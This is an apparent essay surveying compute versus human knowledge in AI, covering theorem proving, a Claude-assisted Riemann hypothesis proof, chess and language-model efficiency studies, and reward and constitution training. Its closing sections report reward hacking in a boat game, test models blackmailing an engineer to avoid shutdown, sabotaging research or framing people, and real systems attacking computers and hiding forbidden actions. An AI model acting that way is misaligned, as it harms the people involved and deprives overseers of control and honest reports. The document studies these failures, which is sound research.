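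Rozanov and colleagues expect human guidance to matter more as feedback becomes slower. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in M attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If each independent attempt at a proof has a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 10,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed, but with 100 attempts the chance is only 9.5%. Expert advice that raised the chance per attempt to 2% would increase the chance of a success in 100 attempts to 87%. A million checks lasting an hour each would take 114 years if run one after another.

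That figure assumes the checks run one after another. With 10,000 running at once, they would take about four days. Running many at once is much easier for a company with graphics chips than for a chemist whose experiments last a week. The kernel tests show that advice can replace some training, but they do not test the main hypothesis because they did not vary the feedback time.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

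Mathematics has much faster feedback. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combined a language model with a deduction engine for plane geometry. The engine contains hand-written rules, such as that two triangles with three matching sides have matching angles. It applies every rule that fits the known facts, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new. Another part of the engine solves equations about angles and lengths.

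Many proofs need a point or line that is not in the original diagram. Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to show that the angles at B and C are equal. If the engine cannot find a proof, the language model might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, because AB equals AC, BD equals CD, and they share AD. The engine can now conclude that the two angles are equal.

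The language model learned to make such suggestions without any human proofs. A program drew random diagrams, and the engine deduced whatever it could from each one. The program then worked backwards from a conclusion to find which points the proof had needed. If a point appeared in the proof but was not needed to state the problem, it became an example of a useful addition. This produced about 100 million training examples.

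DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its deduction engine solved 14 alone, 18 with human-written rules of thumb for adding points to the diagram, and 25 with the language model instead. Learning therefore worked better than human-written rules for choosing which points to add, but the system still used hand-built rules for deduction.

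Those rules are true theorems, so they could not produce a false proof, but they did create an error floor. The original system's language could express only 66% of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and no amount of compute would have let it solve the rest. AlphaGeometry 2's developers raised this share to 88% by extending the language themselves.

DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a more general tool, Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean displays what remains to be proved, the network proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or displays the new goals. To prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², for example, the network might propose induction. Lean would then display two goals, the case n = 0 and the equation n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², which follows from simple algebra.

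AlphaProof searched through possible proof steps much as AlphaZero searched through chess moves, and it learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. Rozanov and colleagues put its training at about 80 million formal problems, with feedback in under a second. Before this, the network had learned from mathematical text, code and human-written Lean proofs. A language model had produced the formal problems by translating about a million problems written by people. Even a wrong translation could be useful, because it was usually still a statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof is thus an example of what Patel described, in which a system starts from human text and improves further by learning from outcomes.

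### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

In July 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 came within one point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal score without a geometry engine or the Lean proof assistant. Both were general language models that wrote their proofs in English.

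| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | General models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points (gold threshold) | 28 (29) | 35 (35) |
| Input | Problems that people had translated into formal languages | The original wording |
| Time | Up to three days for some problems | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Checking of steps | Lean and the geometry engine | Human graders |

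The change fits Sutton's account well. Within a year, general models reached a gold-medal score without the specialised geometry rules or the manual translation. But the problems differed between the two years, and the later models used newer training methods, so the scores do not measure how much the general design contributed.

Google also gave its model human knowledge in the form of a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. Patel cited success on Olympiad problems as evidence that language models can apply what they learn more widely than earlier systems could. Sutton replied that nobody really knows what information such models have already been given, so it is hard to say why they succeed.

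Working without Lean also had a drawback, because people had to read and grade the proofs. This is feasible for an Olympiad, where a solution is at most a few pages long, but it would not be for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part of 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers. Mathematicians care because the zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the range, which is 1,000 for a range of one million.

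On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with Anthropic's language model, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more than people have ever written in Lean. Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper with the proof.

Alpöge chose the direction. He says he had seen two very different ideas work together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the primes. One of the ideas goes back to Sergei Stepanov, who used it to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most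 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated five times, there can be at most 20 solutions.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Claude suggested imitating the repeats with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations from a branch of number theory that Alpöge says he had not mastered. The chain's length is the square root of the range, so for primes up to a million it would have about 1,000 links. Alpöge's summary was that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

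The proof therefore depended on human judgement about which approach was promising, but much less on human knowledge of how to complete it. No experiment shows how far Claude would have got without Alpöge, or with a mathematician who had suggested a different direction.

The people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, spent a day checking the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct on four grounds:

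1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not merely a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

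Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that another check found the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six checkers accepted the new version.

On 22 November, Rubinstein released a 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, that explains the argument for the zeta function. The draft reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright. For at least a few days, mathematicians knew the proof was correct but could not follow all of it.

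### Solving and checking

Lean has outlasted AlphaGeometry's deduction engine at the frontier, although people built both from their knowledge of mathematics. The engine supplied the steps of a proof, so AlphaGeometry could not use an argument that the engine's rules did not cover. Lean only checks whether each step follows from earlier ones, and it accepts a valid proof however clumsy it is and whether a person or a machine found it. Lean therefore does not limit a better solver, which needs a reliable checker even more because it tries more and longer arguments.

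AI systems now use human knowledge of how to solve problems mostly as material to learn from. Claude learned from human writing, and its proof used definitions and theorems from Mathlib as well as published results. To test Sutton's objection properly, researchers would have to train a model without human mathematical writing and see whether it could prove comparable theorems. AlphaGo Zero was that test for Go, but there is no equivalent yet for advanced mathematics.

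Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This is plausible for software, where a program can run tests or check a proof that the code has a required property. Progress would be slower in fields where each test is a slow or expensive experiment, for the reason Rozanov and colleagues give.

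Even a perfect verifier checks only the statement it receives. Suppose someone had written a version of the Riemann hypothesis that covered only zeros with a real part greater than 1. Mathematicians have long known that no such zeros exist, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. Lean cannot detect that Riemann meant something else. The communities' first condition addresses this risk and is the only one of the four that they could not leave to a program.

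## How much progress came from computation and how much from design

In every field covered so far, computers became faster while people improved their methods, so the individual histories cannot show how much each contributed. Researchers have tried to separate the two by comparing many systems over time, or by running old and new methods on equal terms. In these studies, "design" usually means everything except the amount of compute, including better training data and general methods such as the transformer. A large contribution from design therefore would not show that domain knowledge was valuable.

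### Five fields compared

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power explains |
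|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo higher | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo higher | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | Error 0.33°F smaller | 94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 GDT points higher | 87% |
| Oil drilling by BP | 33 | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

The oil figures allow for the fact that drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites.

Each further gain of 242 Elo in chess takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. A program that considers 10 moves at every turn must examine 10,000 positions to look four plies ahead and a million to look six. Weather forecasters face a similar problem, because halving the spacing of their grid in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. Progress was steady only because computing power grew exponentially. In chess it grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years.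 The fitted line implies a gain of 34 Elo a year, close to the actual average of 38 Elo.

The percentages show how closely performance followed computing power, not how much of the improvement it caused. Suppose a chess program's compute doubles every year and its developers add one good idea each year. Compute will explain nearly all the variation in the program's rating, but so will the number of ideas. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields test whether more compute helps, and that organisations would not otherwise have spent so much on it. This is good evidence that compute helped, but it does not establish compute's share of the improvement. Some of the data are also limited. Only five entries in the protein competition had usable figures for compute, and BP was the only one of four oil companies with good enough records.

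Weather forecasting and oil exploration also show that human knowledge can matter even when compute accounts for a large share of progress. Forecasters use their compute to solve physicists' equations for wind, pressure and temperature, and oil companies use theirs to solve equations for waves travelling through rock. More compute made these human-designed priors more useful.

### Old and new chess programs on equal hardware

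Old chess programs still run on modern machines, so experiments can separate the effect of better software from that of faster hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the blogger hippke matched Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on the same modern machine. Rebel lost 1,893 games and drew 18, which put it about 941 Elo behind.

Stockfish was rated 3,630 on modern hardware, so Rebel's rating there would be about 2,689, up from 2,415 on a 1994 computer. The total gap between Rebel on the 1994 computer and Stockfish on modern hardware was 1,215 points. Faster hardware accounts for 274 of those points, or 23%, and software accounts for the other 77%.

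The modern machine gave Rebel about 200 times the compute. By Thompson and colleagues' trend line, this should have added 557 points, about twice the actual gain. Part of the line's slope probably comes from better software that arrived along with the faster machines. Another reason for the gap, according to hippke, is that each further increase in compute adds fewer points than the last.

Hardware mattered more over a shorter period. Between 2013 and 2021, similarly priced processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, which closed half of the 379-point gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. It closed 30% of the gap on the developers' own ratings, which exaggerate the gap because they come from games between versions of Stockfish. The games were fast, and the result might differ with more thinking time.

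New chess software also does well with little compute. Stockfish 13 matched Rebel while examining 20,000 positions per move to Rebel's 16 million, or 800 times fewer. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that a modern engine on a single 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue.

The split between hardware and software depends on which one changes first. In this invented example, the total gain is 1,200 Elo:

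| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| New program | 3,100 | 3,600 |

New hardware adds 300 points to the old program but 500 to the new one, so its share of the total gain is either 25% or 42%. A *Shapley value* averages over the two orders in which the hardware and software could be upgraded, which gives hardware 400 points, or 33%. This is a reasonable convention, but the problem remains that hardware adds more when the software is better.

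Much of the improvement credited to software came from computation done before the match, in training Stockfish's network and playing test games, so the software share does not measure human chess knowledge.

### Efficiency gains in language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how quickly better design reduced the compute needed to train a language model. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been scored on how well they predicted standard texts. They fitted a scaling law in which the same model size and amount of training data yield better predictions each year as methods improve. By their estimate, the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months).

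Over the same period, the compute that developers used doubled about every six months. One year therefore brought two doublings of compute and 12 / 8.4 = 1.43 doublings of efficiency:

2^2 × 2^1.43 ≈ 4 × 2.7 ≈ 10.8

A year of progress improved models as much as a 10.8-fold increase in compute would have with unchanged methods. Over ten years at these rates, compute would grow about a million-fold and efficiency about 20,000-fold. Together that makes 34.3 doublings, of which compute supplies 20, or 58%. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for pairs of models, which attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to better algorithms.

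The main weakness is that newer models also tended to be larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate. No pair of models in the data showed a gain anywhere near 20,000-fold. Ho and colleagues also could not distinguish better algorithms from better training text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho adds that the method relied on the false assumption that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Ho also cites researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

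Multiplying the two factors also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with small models and removed improvements made over the period, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an earlier network that reads text one token at a time. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, which is a reason for caution about multiplying KataGo's separate multipliers. Even with published estimates for the changes they did not test, the total stayed below 100.

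They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformers' error fell more steeply. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to about 10^22 operations, a typical training budget for notable models in 2023, though not for the largest ones:

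| Change | Estimated reduction in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times |
| All combined | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the gain, counted in doublings, and both save more computation as training runs grow. On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was the growing benefit of these two. For example, if a developer trains ever larger transformers without changing their design, the models' efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year compared with LSTMs of equal performance, but does not rise at all compared with ordinary transformers.

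Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so these estimates extrapolate the curves to about 100,000 times more computation than was tested. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and similar effort might have improved the slope of the LSTM's curve.

Even if the estimates are right, the growth of compute may have influenced which methods people invented. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that recent algorithms favour large scale, but suggests that researchers developed such algorithms because compute was growing. If compute budgets had stayed small, researchers might have found better methods for small models. Experiments on existing algorithms cannot rule this out.

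### Estimates from 2026

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the effects of training text and model design separately. The study combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained each combination from scratch, and tested the results on ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is far less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate factors.

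The training text improved because developers gathered far more of it and filtered it better. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers had trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Learned filtering thus partly replaced selection by people's votes, although people still wrote most of the text.

Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and they warn that the balance could be different in large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes in model design were also meant to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't measure.

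Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute 80–90% of the performance of the most capable models to training compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they fitted the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release date and developer. Between the best early model and the best late one, compute grew about 5,000-fold, or 12.3 doublings. Shared improvements in method had the same effect as increasing compute 7.5-fold, or 2.9 doublings.

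Design mattered much more below the frontier. Major developers cut the compute needed to reach one low score by a factor of 50. Some of that saving may come from training small models on the output of larger ones, whose compute researchers usually don't count. The statistical model also gives every system the same return on extra compute. If transformers gain more from extra compute because of their design, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then some of the progress that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute is due to a design that nearly all these models share.

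Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. This includes improvements in training after the initial stage on text. Estimates of around threefold are common, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they agree partly by coincidence, because some concern efficiency in training a model and others efficiency in running it.

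### Twenty years of computer vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, studied what researchers chose to work on. They sampled about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models read each title and abstract and gave it five scores from 0 to 10:

- learning over human engineering
- search over hand-written rules of thumb
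- ability to improve with more computation
- general over specific methods
- basic principles of computation over imitation of the brain

Yousefi and Collins added the five scores to measure agreement with the bitter lesson. In their worked example, the paper that introduced the transformer gets 43 out of 50. Scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, while the score for search did not.

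They also compared the totals with citation counts, year by year. The link was strongest in 2015, when each extra point was associated with about 15% more citations and the scores explained 17% of the variation. In most years they explained less than 10%, and in 2021 almost none. From 2016 to 2021, papers that scored high on search tended to have fewer citations, after controlling for the other four scores. This fits poorly with Sutton's emphasis on search, although the scores overlap so much that their separate effects are uncertain.

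The scoring is partly circular because the instructions to the language models list deep learning as an example of both learning and generality, and hand-crafted features as an example of the opposite. A rising score partly reflects the already well-known fact that vision researchers adopted deep learning. No human experts checked the scores, and the three models hardly agreed on the fifth.

Citations would be weak evidence even if the scores were perfect. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to predict citations, describes them as a noisy measure of scientific value. Researchers cite a paper because it is useful, fashionable or the standard baseline, and those who believe in scaling will cite papers about scaling whether or not they are right. The 2024 papers also had only about a month after their conference to collect citations.

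### Whether the cases were chosen because scaling won

Nielsen's suspicion that Sutton picked favourable examples applies to some of the broader studies too. Thompson and colleagues chose chess and Go because they were famous tests of computing. Their protein data cover only the few groups that reported their compute, and those groups may have been the ones that used a lot of it. A fair test would list fields in advance and count how often a general method overtook a hand-built one, which none of these studies does.

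The closest substitutes are surveys of ordinary algorithms, which Ho and colleagues review. One covered more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with a million items, 30% to 43% of the families improved faster than hardware, while many others hardly improved. Another survey compared programs that search for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Programs from 2019 running on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers.

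Design clearly mattered more in these samples than Sutton's examples suggest. But most of the improved algorithms are general methods. A better program for solving logical conditions helps with any problem people can express in that form, from chip design to timetables. The surveys therefore weaken the claim that most progress came from computation, but they leave open whether knowledge of a particular domain stays useful.

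The best reply to the charge that Sutton selected cases to fit his argument is that some later cases also support it, and he could not have known their results when he wrote in 2019. Stockfish adopted a learned evaluation in 2020, vision transformers arrived the same year, and general language models reached the Olympiad gold-medal standard in 2025. The later record is mixed, however, since convolutional networks remained competitive with transformers and Stockfish's developers went back to designing some of its inputs. It supports a long decline in the use of detailed human knowledge better than it supports Sutton's advice to build in none.

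### Whether "general method" has a fixed meaning

Another objection is that people call a method general only after it has succeeded. Brooks counts convolution as human knowledge, for example, but under Yousefi and Collins's instructions, a convolutional network would count as general because it is a form of deep learning. Sutton's supporters can therefore cite convolutional networks as general methods if they succeed and as built-in knowledge if they fail.

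The claim can also be true by definition. If a general method is defined as one that keeps improving with compute, and a knowledge-based method as one that stops improving, then the general method must outperform the other once there is enough compute.

Both problems shrink if researchers first classify methods only by the range of domains in which they work without redesign, and then measure whether the general methods gain more from compute. SIFT works only on images and MYCIN's rules only on infections, while the transformer handles text, images and molecules with few changes. This classification is clear for most of the history, but some cases are borderline, such as KataGo's whole-board pooling.

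By the same test, the LSTM was also a general method, because it can learn from many kinds of sequence. So the largest efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from replacing one general method with another, and it cannot show whether built-in knowledge of language would have helped.

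## Specifying how a model should behave

Chess players, mathematicians and biologists agreed on what counted as success before anyone built a program to achieve it. There is no agreed way to score an answer to a question about divorce, or to decide how far an AI agent should go to finish a task. Developers who want a model to behave well therefore have to specify the goal itself. Sutton's position is least clear on this kind of human input. Developers' methods have still changed in a familiar direction, from formulas in code to examples of human judgment, and then to written principles that a model learns as text.

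### Hand-written rewards

In reinforcement learning, the designer traditionally writes a *reward function*, a formula that gives each outcome a number. For example, to get a simulated robot to walk, a designer might give it points each second equal to its forward speed in metres per second, plus a bonus of 1 if it is upright. Over ten seconds, walking at 1 metre per second earns 20 points. Sliding on its belly at 2.5 metres per second earns 25, so the robot learns to slide. Raising the bonus to 2 makes walking worth 30. But if the designer raises it to 20, standing still earns 200 points and walking earns only 210.

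Choosing these weights is much like writing a chess evaluation by hand, except that mistakes are harder to notice. Deep Blue's team could discover a bad weight because the machine lost games, but the sliding robot gets an excellent score, so only a person watching it can tell that something is wrong.

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a real case at OpenAI. They trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with the score as the reward. Players are meant to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average.

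More compute would not have helped, because a better learner would only have collected the points more efficiently. The reward function had set a lower limit on the error, measured against what the designers wanted.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the formula with a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from human judgments how to score behaviour. Researchers had tried learning from comparisons on smaller problems, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* is the origin of the method that developers later used for language models. It repeats four steps:

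1. The program acts, and a person watches pairs of short clips of what it did, each one or two seconds long.
2. The person picks the better clip in each pair, or calls it a tie.
3. The reward model learns to give the clips scores that predict these choices.
4. The program learns by trial and error to earn high scores, and its new behaviour provides new clips.

The reward model turns its scores into predictions with the formula

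P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. This is the Elo formula on another scale, where a reward difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

Suppose clip A has a score of 1.2 and clip B a score of 0.2. The difference of 1 means the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.73. If the person does choose A, training widens the gap a little. If the person chooses B, the correction is nearly three times as strong, because the prediction was much further off. It might lower A's score to 0.8 and raise B's to 0.6, which reduces the predicted probability of choosing A to 0.55. Each correction adjusts the network's weights, so it also changes the scores of similar clips that nobody has judged. That is why people needed to judge less than 1% of what the program did.

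Christiano and colleagues compared their method with hand-written rewards on eight simulated robot tasks. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the hand-written reward. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked clearly better than comparisons that a program had generated from the hand-written reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than people's judgment.

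The results on seven Atari games were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, a program learning from the game's score rarely overtook another car by chance, so it had little success to learn from. People gave credit for getting close, and the program trained on their comparisons did better. But comparisons are a poor substitute for a score that already measures the right thing, and in Breakout they never worked as well as the score.

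Human comparisons are most useful for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. People can recognise a backflip without being able to define one in terms of joint angles, just as MYCIN's experts found it easier to correct a mistake than to state a rule.

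### Preference training for language models

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method on the language model GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, published in 2022. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. Ranking nine answers is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because it yields 36 pairs. After training a reward model on these pairs, the researchers trained the language model to maximise, on average,

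r(answer) − β × log(p_new / p_old)

The original model would give the answer with probability p_old, and the model in training gives it with probability p_new. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a curt answer, with reward 0, 90% of the time and a helpful answer, with reward 1, the other 10%. With β at 0.5, the objective is highest when the model gives the helpful answer 45% of the time, and with β at 0.2, 94% of the time. Developers keep some penalty because a model that is optimised too hard against a reward model learns to produce answers that score well without being good.

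People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human judgments, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Raters who had supplied none of the training judgments had similar preferences. By the raters' standard, a modest amount of human judgment improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size. Scaling had made GPT-3 better at continuing text, which was not what the raters wanted. The result is consistent with Sutton's account of how systems reach their goals, but it shows that scaling up training on one objective can be a very inefficient way to achieve another.

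The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model learned a compromise between their standards. Nobody can read that compromise directly, and a developer who wants to change it has to collect new judgments.

### Principles as text

A *constitution* or *model specification* is a developer's written account of how its model should behave and why. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic showed how to train a model with one. They wrote 16 short principles in ordinary English, mostly about avoiding harm, and had a language model apply them.

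A user might ask how to read a partner's private messages, and the model might explain how. The training program then gives the model its answer and one of the principles, chosen at random, with instructions to criticise the answer and write a better one. In the new answer, the model might explain that reading the messages would violate the partner's privacy and suggest talking to the partner instead. After several rounds of revision, the researchers train the model on the final answers, without the criticism.

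In the next stage, the model produces two answers to each request and judges which fits a principle better. If it gives one answer a 0.8 probability of being the better fit, the reward model learns to predict 0.8 for that pair, and training continues as it would with human comparisons. Bai and colleagues still used human judgments of helpfulness, but replaced tens of thousands of human comparisons for harmlessness with a list of principles short enough to read in minutes. Raters preferred the resulting model to one trained on human judgments of harmfulness.

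Unlike a hand-written formula, this method improves with scale. In a test of 438 comparisons, larger models were better at choosing the more helpful, honest and harmless answer, and they improved further when they reasoned step by step first. A better model can therefore apply the same principles more accurately, without anyone rewriting them.

With constitutional AI, the model that answers users may never have been trained on the text of the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment*, published by Melody Guan and colleagues in December 2024, teaches the model the text itself. A model receives a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, then reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. Another model, which also has the policy, discards poor examples. The researchers then remove the policy from the requests and train on the remaining reasoning and answers, so the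 model has to learn to recall the rules and apply them. Later, a judge model that can see the policy rewards good answers. People write the policy, but they don't write or grade these answers. On some of the harder tests, the trained model followed the policy better when it had more time to reason.

Both methods still need human principles, but unlike MYCIN's rules, these principles have no precise conditions. Given a principle such as "avoid helping people invade others' privacy", the model has to use what it has learned from human writing about parents, children and phones to work out whether the principle covers a parent checking a child's phone. This lets a short text cover cases its writers never considered. But the principle's influence is spread across billions of weights, so nobody can tell from reading the text exactly how the model will apply it.

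### Training Claude on reasons

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. A model would have a goal, tools such as email, and an unethical way to protect itself or its goal. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace Claude's failures mainly to gaps in its safety training, the vast majority of which was ordinary conversation without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting Claude fell back on patterns from its original training text, which includes many stories about AIs that misbehave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

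The researchers experimented on older models whose original training ended before the tests became public, so the models could not have read about the tests. They first tried the obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 generated transcripts in which an AI had an opportunity to misbehave similar to those in the tests and did not take it. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

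| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The AI behaved properly in every transcript, whether or not it gave reasons. To get these reasons, the researchers told the model that generated the examples to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and deleted these instructions before training. They also tried selecting examples with the reward model Anthropic used at the time, but this worked even worse than checking only that the AI had behaved properly. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude, was bad at judging how an AI should act in such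 a situation.

The most efficient training data was the least similar to the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The AI gives advice and has no tools and nothing at stake. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of cases like the test, which is about 28 times as much data.

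Claude wrote both the users' questions and the advice, starting from sections of its constitution. Finally, it compared each answer with the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this last step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training, so the advice format achieved little by itself. Most of the improvement came from carefully applying the principles, which a program did thousands of times after people had written them once.

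Training on cases like the test can also hide a problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model to benefit from the newer methods. A low blackmail rate in the tests was therefore no longer good evidence that a model would behave well elsewhere.

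Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, written like ordinary web pages and articles, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In a separate experiment, training on a large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither was designed around the test. Documents taught the constitution's contents better than questions and answers with the same information. The researchers attribute this to models acquiring most of their factual knowledge from documents, whereas unfamiliar claims in a conversation may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

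The stories could show why a character acted as it did, as well as what it did. Many described ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI set boundaries or handled criticism calmly. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked. The benefits of the documents lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, when developers tend to worry that earlier training will wear off.

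These results fit part of Sutton's argument, since the methods improved with more data and a model produced that data. A human-designed prior also made training far more efficient. But the experiments used mainly small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, so the 28-fold saving could grow or shrink in larger models. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. Even after training, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

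### How far the training generalises

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then the failures were no longer confined to fictional tests. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

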